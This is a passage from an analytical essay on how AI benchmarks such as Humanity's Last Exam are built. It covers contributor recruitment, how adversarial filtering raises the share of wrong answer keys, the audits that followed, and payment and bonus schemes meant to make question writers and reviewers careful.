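Other projects have offered different rewards or asked for a different kind of question. *Global PIQA* (2025), whose main reward was also co-authorship, tests common sense in 141 language varieties by having a model pick the correct solution to an everyday problem. The organisers recruited through online communities, social media, personal contacts and grassroots groups that work on languages with little digital text. For 136 of the varieties, contributors wrote new examples in the language instead of translating them. More than 350 people from over 65 countries took part, about a third as many people as Humanity's Last Exam attracted, but from more countries.

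The comparison isn't entirely fair, since far more people can write about everyday life in their own culture than can write a PhD-level question. Still, it shows that organisers can attract a very different mix of people by changing the invitation, while still offering authorship and using a format that software can mark.

Changing the answer format also allows questions that Humanity's Last Exam excluded. *IMProofBench* (2025) collects research-level mathematics problems that require a proof. Its website publicly ranks contributors by measures such as their number of accepted questions. It also lets them see AI solutions to their own problems for free, similar to the free access cesaregardito had. People have to grade the proofs, which takes more expert time than checking a number.

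Even within mathematics, the rules affect what people write about. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) let contributors submit a question if no more than three of five models answered it correctly, which is far more lenient than requiring all five to fail. But contributors could not rely on unpublished proofs, and many would have preferred to write about their current research. Humanity's Last Exam accepted material from unpublished research, which attracts people with something new to ask but makes the answers harder for outsiders to check.

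*Soohak* (2026), another mathematics benchmark, attracted both students and professors by paying for accepted questions. Of the 101 contributors to its main submission system, 86 had at least one question accepted. The five most prolific invited contributors were all students, who sent in 434 questions, most of which went into a part of the benchmark called Soohak-Mini. The top earners were mostly faculty members, and their questions mostly went into the part called Challenge. Counting questions alone would have made the students look more valuable. Contributors also had to hand over all rights to their accepted questions, which may deter researchers who hope to use the same material in a paper.

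Some calls require so much technical work that they select for programmers, whatever the subject. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents make good use of written guides to a type of task. It ran like an open-source software project, and 142 people from universities and industry submitted 400 candidate tasks. Each submission needed instructions, a computing environment, a reference solution and a program to check the result. A surgeon with a good idea for a task would probably have needed an engineer's help to submit it.

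*GameAnything* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build video games, makes the least generous offer. Contributors get no money, and five accepted tasks earn them a mention in the acknowledgements. Authorship requires ten accepted tasks and helping the team connect a complete new game to its platform, whereas Humanity's Last Exam required only one question. The call dates from November 2026, so it is too early to say who will answer it, but people who already enjoy making games seem most likely to.

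### Specialists whom nobody would have thought to hire

The main argument for an open call is that it can bring in subjects the organisers wouldn't think to look for. A benchmark builder with a hiring budget can advertise for a chemist or a lawyer, but is unlikely to advertise for someone who knows the tail anatomy of hummingbirds. Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another that requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

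An organiser who wrote only to university departments would also have missed many contributors. More than 150 people in the *Nature* paper's author list give their affiliation as "Independent Researcher", and Phan and colleagues list a beekeeping consultancy and a dance school among the contributors' affiliations. These affiliations don't show which subjects the contributors wrote about, though.

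An open call can't guarantee enough questions in each subject. Humanity's Last Exam covers over a hundred subjects but has only about 1,475 questions outside mathematics, so subjects other than mathematics have fewer than 15 questions each on average. A score of 50% on 15 questions has a margin of error of about 25 points in either direction. The hummingbird question can show that a model doesn't know about one bone, but it is very weak evidence of how well the model knows bird anatomy. *SuperGPQA* limited this problem by requiring at least 50 questions per subfield.

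*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, combined the two approaches. Its organisers approached experts directly and took submissions through a website. They also set up an advisory committee of industry professionals to make sure that the tasks covered their list of fields. A committee can notice that a field is missing and look for someone to cover it, but only if the field is on its list. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam could have done something similar with their thousands of late submissions by taking the thinly covered subjects first. That would have worked only if enough of the late submissions came from engineers and historians rather than mathematicians.

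## What happens to a test when every question that models can answer is thrown out?

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could write questions on almost any academic subject, provided that leading models got them wrong. This condition, called adversarial filtering, makes a test hard, but it also changes what a score means and raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key.

### The rule

The submission website tried each text-only question on six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. It used only the first four for questions with an image. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong.

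The exception for multiple choice makes a large difference. Suppose six models know nothing about a question and guess at random among five options. All six will miss only 26% of the time, so a rule without the exception would reject about three-quarters of such questions because of lucky guesses. With one correct answer allowed, the chance of passing is

$$0.8^6 + 6 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.66$$

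The methods section of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives the "all but one" version of the rule, whereas under the main text's version, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The two versions agree for a text question with five options, since one correct answer out of six is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. They disagree for an image question with five options, since one correct answer out of four is 25%.

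Under either version, the website could only compare a model's answer with the writer's. If the writer was wrong and the model was right, the website counted this as a failure by the model and let the question through. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the published benchmark. The question asks where the damage is in a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's movements. The answer key gave the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. This is standard neuroanatomy, so the question probably looked hard only because its key was wrong.

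### Where the idea came from

Language researchers were filtering questions this way well before 2024. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Yixin Nie and colleagues showed crowd workers a short passage and asked them to write a sentence that a model would misjudge. The model had to decide whether the sentence followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. Other people checked the sentences that fooled the model. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the exercise, for three rounds in all. Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, extended this to several language tasks and let people keep writing new examples to fool current models.

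Critics soon objected that these datasets measured the weaknesses of whichever model did the filtering. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that filtering can remove questions that test skills a task requires, because the filter model already has those skills. A reading test built this way might have almost no questions that test ordinary reading.

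Jason Phang and colleagues tested the objection in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 models as filters. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models could change with the choice of filter. The remaining examples also included a disproportionate number on which human annotators disagreed, so the filter was selecting for doubtful answer keys as well as for difficulty.

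### How wrong answer keys pile up

In an invented example, writers submit 1,000 draft questions, 900 with correct answer keys and 100 with wrong ones. The models' answers match 80% of the correct keys, so those questions are thrown out and 180 remain. They match only 5% of the wrong keys, by making the same mistake as the writer, so 95 of those questions remain. Filtering alone has raised the share of questions with wrong keys from 10% to about 35%.

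In general, if a share *e* of drafts have wrong keys, and models match a share *s* of the sound keys and a share *t* of the wrong ones, the wrong share after filtering is

$$W = \frac{e(1-t)}{e(1-t) + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

Better models have a higher *s*. The table keeps everything else as in the example:

| Sound keys that models match | Sound questions left | Wrong-key questions left | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
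| 50% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 80% | 180 | 95 | 35% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 95 | 91% |

Better models therefore make careful review more necessary. To bring the share of wrong keys down to 5% without rejecting any sound questions, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the wrong keys in the second row and 97.5% in the third. Each question also becomes harder to review, because few people can answer the sound ones that remain.

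Models' answers sometimes make a writer reconsider, which the example assumes never happens. The mathematician cesaregardito found that in three cases a model had a better answer than his own. Writers can use the filter to find errors in the answer key by studying the models' answers, but those who want a question accepted have little reason to look for errors after seeing every model "fail".

About 19% of the logged attempts for Humanity's Last Exam got past the models. At that rate, if 3% of the drafts had wrong answer keys, about 15% of the surviving questions would be wrong. If 6% did, the figure would be 31%. These estimates assume that each attempt was a separate draft, that models matched 5% of the wrong keys, and that reviewers caught none of the errors. Under those assumptions, writers could have been quite careful and still produced a benchmark with many faulty questions.

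### What the audits found

The organisers audited the benchmark twice before releasing it, each time on a sample of 200 questions. They recruited students from top US universities to solve the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The first audit turned up several common problems, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounded numbers. A question was also more suspect if reviewers had rejected most of its author's submissions. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set and then ran the second audit. They put the expert disagreement rate at 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. This rate is the share of questions whose answer key qualified reviewers still dispute after checking.

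In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, published a much higher figure for part of the benchmark. It combined human review with AI-backed analysis and estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

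One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse pointed out that scientists have only made a few atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. Another question was about snakeflies, which are predatory insects. According to the answer key, people have recorded adults feeding on nectar, but FutureHouse's experts could find no such record.

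A third question asked how long a single-dose ampoule of a drug remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer in the answer key was one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert both read the US standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately. The mistake may have come from a misleading slide in an online presentation, which also misleads AI research tools. A tool therefore gets the mark if it finds the slide but not if it reads the standard correctly. The 5% in the invented example stands for cases like these.

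Conflicting published evidence doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. The literature may be wrong, or the key may rest on a rare observation in a paper that nobody found. FutureHouse also makes tools for this kind of search, so it had some commercial interest in the result. But the organisers reached a fairly close figure in their own follow-up.

### Five minutes to check a solution

FutureHouse put much of the blame on the review process. Phan and colleagues had told reviewers that they need not verify a question's full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* paper omits the five-minute limit but confirms that reviewers mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines, because many questions were too specialised for them to verify every solution.

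In five minutes, a reviewer can spot an ambiguous question or a missing unit, but can rarely work through a research-level calculation or find out what snakeflies eat. The experts on *SuperGPQA* needed more than half an hour for each suspicious question.

The organisers could not have solved all of the roughly 13,000 questions they had to review, but they could have fully checked the 2,500 they were about to publish. At an hour each and an illustrative $100 an hour, that would have cost $250,000, half as much as the prizes. Finding the right person to check each question also takes time, though, and that might have been a bigger obstacle than money. A biologist who can check the snakefly question may not be able to check the one about the bone in a hummingbird's tail.

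### The organisers' reply

The organisers answered FutureHouse with a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

The organisers gave several reasons for preferring the lower number. Reviewers sometimes missed something crucial that another reviewer knew, such as a decades-old paper, so a lone objection could be mistaken. Some questions drew on contributors' own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily confirm from the literature. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option on the list, while critics had looked for published support for the answer as if the question were open-ended. The organisers added that doctors often disagree about complex health topics, and that other well-known benchmarks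 have similar disagreement rates.

The argument about lone objections is good. When more people considered the objections, the figure fell from 25% to 18%, which means about 28% of them were dropped. If the same share of FutureHouse's objections had been dropped, its 29% would have become roughly 21%. The two sides were therefore closer than their headline figures suggest, and differed mostly over how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty.

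Questions drawn from personal research experience are harder to defend. Such a question may well have a correct answer key, and it can test knowledge that isn't on the internet. But if no outsider can confirm the answer, nobody can tell whether a model that gives a different one is wrong. Users of a benchmark with many such questions have to trust the writers.

Even 18% is a lot for a test of the best models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2025) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors. MMLU's builders didn't filter its questions against leading models, but the questions are also much easier to check, so filtering can't explain all of the difference.

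Measuring the filter's effect would also require auditing a sample of the rejected drafts. If 5% of the rejected questions and 18% of the published ones had wrong answer keys, filtering would be the likely cause of the difference. If both figures were around 18%, the writers would simply have made many mistakes.

### Repairs

The organisers began looking for errors well before FutureHouse's audit. After the first release they launched a bug bounty, which Scale AI described as a reward for finding less obvious problems. The organisers checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find. The bounty ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers settled on the 2,500 questions soon afterwards.

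Models' scores hardly changed after this clean-up, but that is weak evidence of how many errors there had been. If a model scores 8% on 2,700 questions, deleting 200 that it had no chance of getting right raises its score only to 8.6%. Wrong answer keys barely affect the score of a model that fails nearly every question, but they matter more as models improve. A perfect model would score about 85% on a test with 15% wrong keys, so the scale above that limit, which the organisers call the noise ceiling, measures nothing useful.

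The organisers' longer-term answer is HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report problems. The Center for AI Safety released a new version on 17 September 2026, according to Scale AI's leaderboard page, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The release also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the organisers' private set. By then the original needed a successor, as the top score of 54.8% on its public leaderboard shows.

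Replacing questions with harder ones can again raise the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose the private set has 100 questions, 15 of them with wrong keys, and the organisers choose the ones that current models fail. If models match 55% of the sound keys and 5% of the wrong ones, about 38 sound questions and 14 faulty ones remain, so the share with wrong keys rises from 15% to 27%. Reviewers would need to check the replacements at least as carefully as the original questions.

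### An outside team rechecks everything

The largest audit so far is *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including the team behind its Qwen models. It covered all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then decided on each question and accepted 668 unchanged.

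If a question seemed flawed but fixable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction. Models could suggest corrections too, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" group, each with a note on the expertise needed to resolve it.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which has no effect on a model's score, so fewer than 1,143 answer keys were wrong. Zhai and colleagues' results allow a better estimate of how many revisions could affect scores, at least for the text-only questions. GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, a gain of 38 points. It gained about ten points across the whole text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 26% of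 the text-only set. Scores for four of the other six models with published results give the same figure, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%.

The team changed the wording or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions. Some of these changes only fixed notation or formatting, especially in computer science, so fewer than a quarter were corrected for a wrong answer key. But the uncertain group probably contains some wrong keys too.

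The repaired questions were also easier than the rest. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on them, against about 40% on the questions whose wording and answer the team had left unchanged. Grok 4.1 scored about 43% and 24% respectively. This would be expected if many of the faulty questions had never been hard and had passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. The oculomotor question is one example.

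There are less flattering explanations, however. The unrepaired questions include the uncertain ones, where wrong keys may be lowering the scores. And because models helped to find faults and propose repairs, some of the new keys may be biased towards the answers that models tend to give, which would raise scores even where the original key was right. There is no sign that Alibaba favoured its own model, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, about the same as its competitors. Specialists could settle the matter by answering a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the models' answers.

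The uncertain group is also evidence of a shortage of reviewers. Zhai and colleagues recruited specialists in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and attempted repairs only in those fields. In mathematics, they could usually decide whether the answer key was right, and they judged it wrong for 37% of the questions they had not accepted unchanged. In engineering, the humanities and the social sciences, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers undecided. Some of those questions may have no answer that experts would agree on, but for others the team may have lacked a reviewer with the right expertise. The benchmark also has few questions in these subjects.

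When Zhai and colleagues repaired badly worded questions, the models' confidence in their answers rose by between 2 and 11 percentage points on average. Low confidence could therefore help reviewers decide which questions to check first. It can't replace reviewers, because a model may also be unsure about a question that is clear but very hard.

### Scores near zero

When the organisers tested the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had used all four models to filter the questions. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design".

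The models' scores weren't exactly zero, because models don't give the same answer every time. If a model gets a question right on 30% of its attempts, there is a 70% chance that it will fail when the writer tests the question. The question then stays in the test, and the model may get it right later. The organisers could have removed more of these questions by testing each one many times, but they chose to leave them in.

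Lucky guesses add to the noise. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. A model that guessed on all of them and got everything else wrong could expect to score up to 4.8%, which is more than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro did. The differences among those three are very weak evidence of which one knows more. The organisers warn that small movements near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

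The low scores don't measure the share of expert-level questions that models could answer. Writers in the same project made more than 70,000 attempts, and models answered about 81% of them well enough to block the question. That is far above the 2.7% score, but it isn't a fair measure of the models' ability either, because many of the attempts were probably early, easy ones or repeated versions of one idea.

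A benchmark builder could avoid this confusion by keeping a random sample of the rejected questions and publishing results for both sets. Readers could use the hard questions to compare the best models, but they would learn more about how often a model can help a chemist by combining the two results, weighted by how many questions of each kind the writers had submitted.

### Which models the filter penalises

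Suppose models A and B each answer 60% of the draft questions correctly, and B is no more likely to fail the questions A fails than any others. The test builder filters with A alone, keeping the 40% of drafts that A got wrong. A then scores zero on the test and B scores 60%, even though they are equally good. If they had failed on the same drafts, both would score zero and the comparison would be fair. Real models' failures partly overlap, because the models learn from much of the same text.

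Humanity's Last Exam reduced the problem by filtering questions with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the penalty didn't fall on only one company's models. The published scores show no obvious advantage for models that weren't used to filter questions. DeepSeek R1, which wasn't one of the filters, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, about the same as o1's 8.0% on the full set. But the two sets differ slightly and each score has a margin of error of more than one percentage point, so a modest penalty for o1 could easily go unnoticed.

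Any penalty to the models used to filter the questions in 2024 should matter less as new models replace them. GPT-5 scored 25.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%, although earlier models from the same companies were used in the filtering. The problem returns each time the builders of a rolling benchmark use current models to choose new questions.

### The pull towards trivia

A writer can produce a question that a model can't answer by using a problem that takes difficult reasoning or a fact that hardly anyone has written down. The fact is usually quicker to find. Humanity's Last Exam allowed both, and the *Nature* paper lists precise historical details, trivia and local customs among the acceptable kinds of highly specific knowledge.

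Stronger filters probably make obscure facts more attractive to question writers. cesaregardito found that models can fail an unusual calculation that isn't necessarily harder than well-known mathematics. FutureHouse complained that the filter had encouraged "gotcha" questions, and argued that the question about oganesson was trivia rather than PhD-level research.

Still, mathematics makes up 41% of the benchmark, and many of those problems need long chains of reasoning. Knowing obscure facts can also be useful, for example in treating a rare disease. But the benchmark combines both abilities in one total score, so if a model's score rises by ten points, it may have become better at reasoning or it may have trained on more obscure texts. Obscure facts are also particularly hard to review, because a fact that models haven't seen is often new to the reviewer too.

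### Filtering with other models

FACTS, a Google benchmark of factual accuracy, filtered its questions with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and then tested different models. As a result, no tested model was put at a disadvantage by facing questions that were kept because it had failed them. Open-weight models also remain available in the same version, so another team can rerun the filter years later, whereas a company may withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service.

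Filtering with open-weight models doesn't remove every bias. An open-weight model may share more training data, and so more blind spots, with its own company's other models than with a competitor's. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the leading ones, so they filter out fewer easy questions, which may be unacceptable to a builder who wants the hardest possible test.

A weaker filter has the advantage of leaving a smaller share of questions with wrong keys. In the invented example, a filter that matched 60% of the sound keys instead of 80% would leave 360 sound questions and the same 95 with wrong keys, so the wrong share would be 21% instead of 35%. But reviewers would have more questions to read, and they would still have to work through the answers to find the 95.

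## Which payment rules make writers and reviewers careful?

A reviewer might need an hour to work through a hard answer but only ten minutes to skim and approve it. If she is paid $20 per item, she earns $20 an hour by working carefully and $120 an hour by skimming. Many reviewers would still do the work properly, but they would earn less.

Benchmark builders mostly use one of four payment rules, or some mixture of them:

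| Payment rule | How to earn more | What goes unrewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay per item | Finish more items | Time spent checking |
| Hourly pay | Work more hours | Finishing, or being right |
| Prizes for the best items | Produce a few outstanding items | Sound items that are merely good |
| Bonuses tied to how other people answer | Get the required answers from validators | Being right when the validators are wrong |

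*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, pays for each exam question that isn't already public, or offers co-authorship instead. The rate rises with volume, from $0.50 per question for 300 to 500 questions to $0.70 for more than 1,200. Each higher rate applies to the whole batch, so 500 questions earn $250 and 501 earn $300.60, before any extras. The 501st question therefore adds $50.60 to the payment, regardless of its quality. This matters less for old exam papers, which someone has presumably already checked, than it would for newly written questions.

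Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, which suits work where one claim takes two minutes to check and the next takes an hour. But the builder also pays for slow or inattentive work. *DeepFact* guarded against this by paying its PhD students only if they passed a hidden quality check. The work took more than 400 hours, or about $12,000 at the average rate of $30 an hour.

Prizes, such as those for Humanity's Last Exam, encourage ambitious questions, but a writer who suspects her answer key is wrong loses nothing by entering the question anyway.

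### Paying writers for other people's answers

The fourth rule can reward a question for being both hard and correct. *QuALITY* (2021), a reading test with long passages, paid writers $12.50 per passage plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most validators agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question answerable and unambiguous, and most got it wrong under time pressure.

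Suppose a writer submits two questions. On the first, careful readers agree with her answer and hurried readers miss it, so she earns the $1.20 bonus. On the second, she has marked the wrong option as correct. Hurried readers don't choose that option, but neither do careful readers, so she earns no bonus. She would also earn no bonus for a question that everyone found easy. On average, 4.2 questions per passage earned the bonus, which brought a writer's pay to $17.54.

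*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) used a riskier rule. It paid writers $2 per question and another $1 if the question fooled a model. Writers could also earn this bonus through the wrong answer keys that adversarial filtering lets through, but five people later answered each question, so the project had a way to find these errors.

A bonus of $1.20 would mean little to a specialist who earns $100 an hour, since it pays for 43 seconds of her time. Even for *QuALITY*'s writers, the risk of losing the job may have mattered more. The organisers dropped anyone who both earned the bonus on fewer than 40% of questions and met the first two conditions on fewer than 75%. This rule removed two writers.

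GPQA's science questions were meant to have a similar combination of properties. Specialists in the field should get them right, and skilled people from other fields should get them wrong, even with web access. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, report that GPQA paid about $95 an hour, with a heavy share in bonuses, and validated questions in three stages. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts the experts' accuracy at 65% and the non-experts' at 34%, so about a third of the experts' answers differed from the answer key.

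Even at that rate of pay, fewer than half of the 448 questions in the main set met the strictest standard. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the 198 "diamond" questions are those that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. The figures of 65% and 34% must describe a wider set, because on the diamond questions the experts were right by definition and the non-experts could average at most 33%.

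GPQA is now mainly of historical interest. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI dates its saturation to the winter of 2025, two years after its release, and thinks the expense of having many experts review each question was worth it. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated". Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and the top score in its archive is 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Two years is a long time for a benchmark to remain useful, but nobody can tell how much the bonuses contributed to that and how much the validation did.

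### A bonus for the better review

Jin and colleagues built KINA, a benchmark of 899 multiple-choice questions in 261 narrow disciplines, and applied the idea of a bonus to reviewers. They worry about what they call lazy consensus, in which two reviewers on flat pay both approve a doubtful question because they lose nothing by doing so. They blame this for many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam, which seems only partly fair given the five-minute limit on checking solutions.

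A KINA draft goes to review only if at least three of five leading models get it wrong. Two reviewers then assess it independently, without knowing who the other is. They check six things, including the facts, the sources, the logic and whether the wrong options are plausible. Both receive base pay, and the one who writes the better review also receives a bonus if that review meets a quality standard. The organisers audit a random 5 to 10% of approved items and penalise both reviewers if they find an item is flawed.

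How large does the bonus have to be? Let Δ*C* be the most that careful work costs a reviewer, in money terms, compared with careless work. Let Δ*p*<sub>min</sub> be the smallest amount by which careful work raises her chance of winning. Being careful pays if

$$B > \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta p_{\min}}$$

If careful work costs her $20 and raises her chance of winning a bonus by 0.25, an $80 bonus adds $20 to her expected pay, so any larger bonus makes the effort worthwhile.

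The formula uses the *smallest* gain because her chance of winning also depends on how hard the other reviewer works. Here is an invented example with a $90 bonus. The last column leaves out base pay, which is the same in every row.

| Her review | The other review | Her chance of the bonus | Expected bonus minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careless | 60% | $34.00 |
| Careless | Careless | 30% | $27.00 |
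| Careful | Careful | 45% | $20.50 |
| Careless | Careful | 20% | $18.00 |

Careful work raises her chance of earning the bonus by 30 percentage points if her colleague is careless and by 25 if her colleague is careful. With a $70 bonus, being careful would add $21 to her expected pay in the first case, which covers the $20 of effort, but only $17.50 in the second. With a $90 bonus, she would do better by being careful in both cases.

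Paying a bonus for careful reviews requires someone who can tell a good review from a bad one. If the scoring is so noisy that careful work raises a reviewer's chance of earning the bonus by only five percentage points, the bonus has to exceed $400. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem fails if careful work doesn't raise the chance at all.

Their description of the scoring is also ambiguous. The theorem requires a score for the quality of each *review*, but in the workflow the reviewers rate the *question* on six criteria, and the bonus depends on the weighted sum of those ratings. Taken literally, this would give the bonus to whichever reviewer rated the question higher, which gives reviewers a reason to be generous. Presumably the organisers check the ratings first, since they call the score "validated". But then each item needs a third person who understands it, who may be hard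 to find in a small field.

### How two reviewers could beat the scheme

2077AI's project page, *KINA Benchmark*, calls collusion "irrational at equilibrium" under this design, but the theorem proves less than that. Jin and colleagues argue that two reviewers can't agree to slack off and share the bonus, because a poor review that wins still has to meet the required standard. In the example, however, reviewers can expect $27 each if both are careless and only $20.50 each if both are careful.

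This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by breaking an agreement but both lose if both break it. If the two reviewers never meet again, each should secretly do the work, so the agreement should collapse. If they review together for months, each can punish the other for breaking it, so the agreement may hold.

This problem also arises with other numbers. Under the theorem's assumptions, when the bonus equals Δ*C*/Δ*p*<sub>min</sub>, two careful reviewers are never better off than two careless ones, because part of what a reviewer gains by working harder comes at the other's expense. In the example, two careful reviewers do better than two careless ones only if the bonus exceeds $133. Even then, until the bonus passes $200, they would do better still by taking turns, with only one working carefully on each item.

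Jin and colleagues say that the theorem does not rule out collusion over repeated items or prove that reviewers will report honestly. They rely on audits to prevent collusion. In the example, two careless reviewers gain $6.50 each per item. If a fifth of the items they approve are flawed and the organisers audit 10% of approvals, audits will catch them on 2% of these items, so the penalty must cost each of them more than $325 to deter them. Losing future work could easily cost that much, and KINA permanently removes reviewers who keep approving flawed items. Hiding the reviewers' identities also helps, but less in a discipline where the few qualified people already know each other, for example because they had the same supervisor.

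The threat of removal also weakens the case against flat pay. In the basic theorem, a reviewer on flat pay has no reason to make an effort she would rather avoid. But if she expects to earn $1,000 from future reviews, and careless work on one item raises her risk of removal by two percentage points, she stands to lose $20 on average, which is enough to justify the effort without a bonus. An extension of the theorem shows that the bonus can be smaller when reviewers value future work. So the most useful comparison would be between two groups that both face audits and removal, only one of which can earn the bonus.

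### KINA's results

KINA's records allow only a rougher comparison. The first 1,000 or so submissions were reviewed under flat pay and without audits. The organisers then introduced the bonus and the audits together.

| Measure | Flat pay | Bonus and audits |
|---|---|---|
| Items that reviewers sent back or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer found and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
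| Approved items that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

Jin and colleagues call the first measure the caught-flaw rate, but it is a share of items, not of flaws. It could also rise if the later drafts were worse, or if reviewers became fussier about formatting. The fall in the second measure is consistent with both reviewers working harder, but the measure would also fall if they learned to look for the same obvious faults.

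The drop in audit failures is the most direct evidence, because it concerns mistakes that got past both reviewers. But it probably involves few items. Even if reviewers had approved all 1,000 early items and the organisers had audited 10% of them, a failure rate of 8.7% would mean about nine items. The early phase also had no audit, so its failure rate presumably comes from a later check, perhaps by a different standard.

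The date of submission decided which rule applied, so this was not a controlled experiment. By the second phase, the reviewers had more practice and some of the weaker ones may have left. Jin and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such changes, and describe the figures as consistent with the theorem, not as proof that the bonus worked. The bonus and the audits also began at the same time, so even a real improvement might have come entirely from the audits. A better test would assign each new item at random to one rule or the other and include some items with deliberate errors, so that the organisers knew how many of these errors there were to find.

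The reviews didn't catch everything either. About a third of the items needed at least one more round of repair before final acceptance. Many of these had an ambiguous explanation or options that didn't quite match the question. AI agents searched for evidence against the answer and proposed changes, and a human reviewer then scored the revised item.

### What other experiments found

Researchers are split on whether to pay study participants bonuses. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described how participants were paid, 47 combined base pay with a bonus and 41 mentioned only base pay.

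In the most direct experiment on payment rules, participants told the truth more often under fixed pay than under peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answers predict somebody else's. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes this earlier study, which took place on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

If two reviewers earn more when their verdicts match, they can both approve everything without reading it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof that, in the simplest case of two people and one yes-or-no question, any basic scheme of this kind that makes honesty a stable strategy also has a stable strategy that ignores the question and pays better. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) lists half a dozen papers that make similar objections.

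However, the experiment is weak evidence about specialists. The task took almost no effort, so a bonus could do little to make people work harder. The researchers explained the payoffs but did not point out that honesty was a good strategy if others were honest too. KINA also pays reviewers for doing better than a colleague rather than for agreeing with one.

Builders can avoid relying on colleagues' answers by hiding questions whose answers they already know, often called golden questions, among the other tasks. In the 2022 reading study, these made up about 10% of the validators' tasks. Validators who got at least 80% right earned an extra $0.50, and those who got fewer than 60% right couldn't take part in later rounds.

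Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, calculated that under such a bonus, the loss from not being able to see a worker's effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 to 100 golden questions cuts the loss by a little more than half. The questions should have answers that are beyond doubt and should look like all the others. In experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, such questions revealed people's behaviour better than standard attention checks. This is evidence that golden questions can detect carelessness, but not that a bonus reduces it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue from a related model that bonuses and monitoring work best together.

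Specialist reviewers rarely handle enough items for a bonus based on planted errors to work well. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 items, four of which contain planted errors, and must catch at least 80% of those errors to earn the bonus. She has to catch all four, because three would be only 75%. A careful reviewer who catches each error 90% of the time would catch all four only 66% of the time, so about a third of careful reviewers would miss the bonus through bad luck.

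*Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which an expert gives her first opinion of whether a test item is sound, then decides what evidence to look for and how hard to look. In this model, the buyer's best contract pays nothing for the opinion and rewards only evidence that the buyer can verify.

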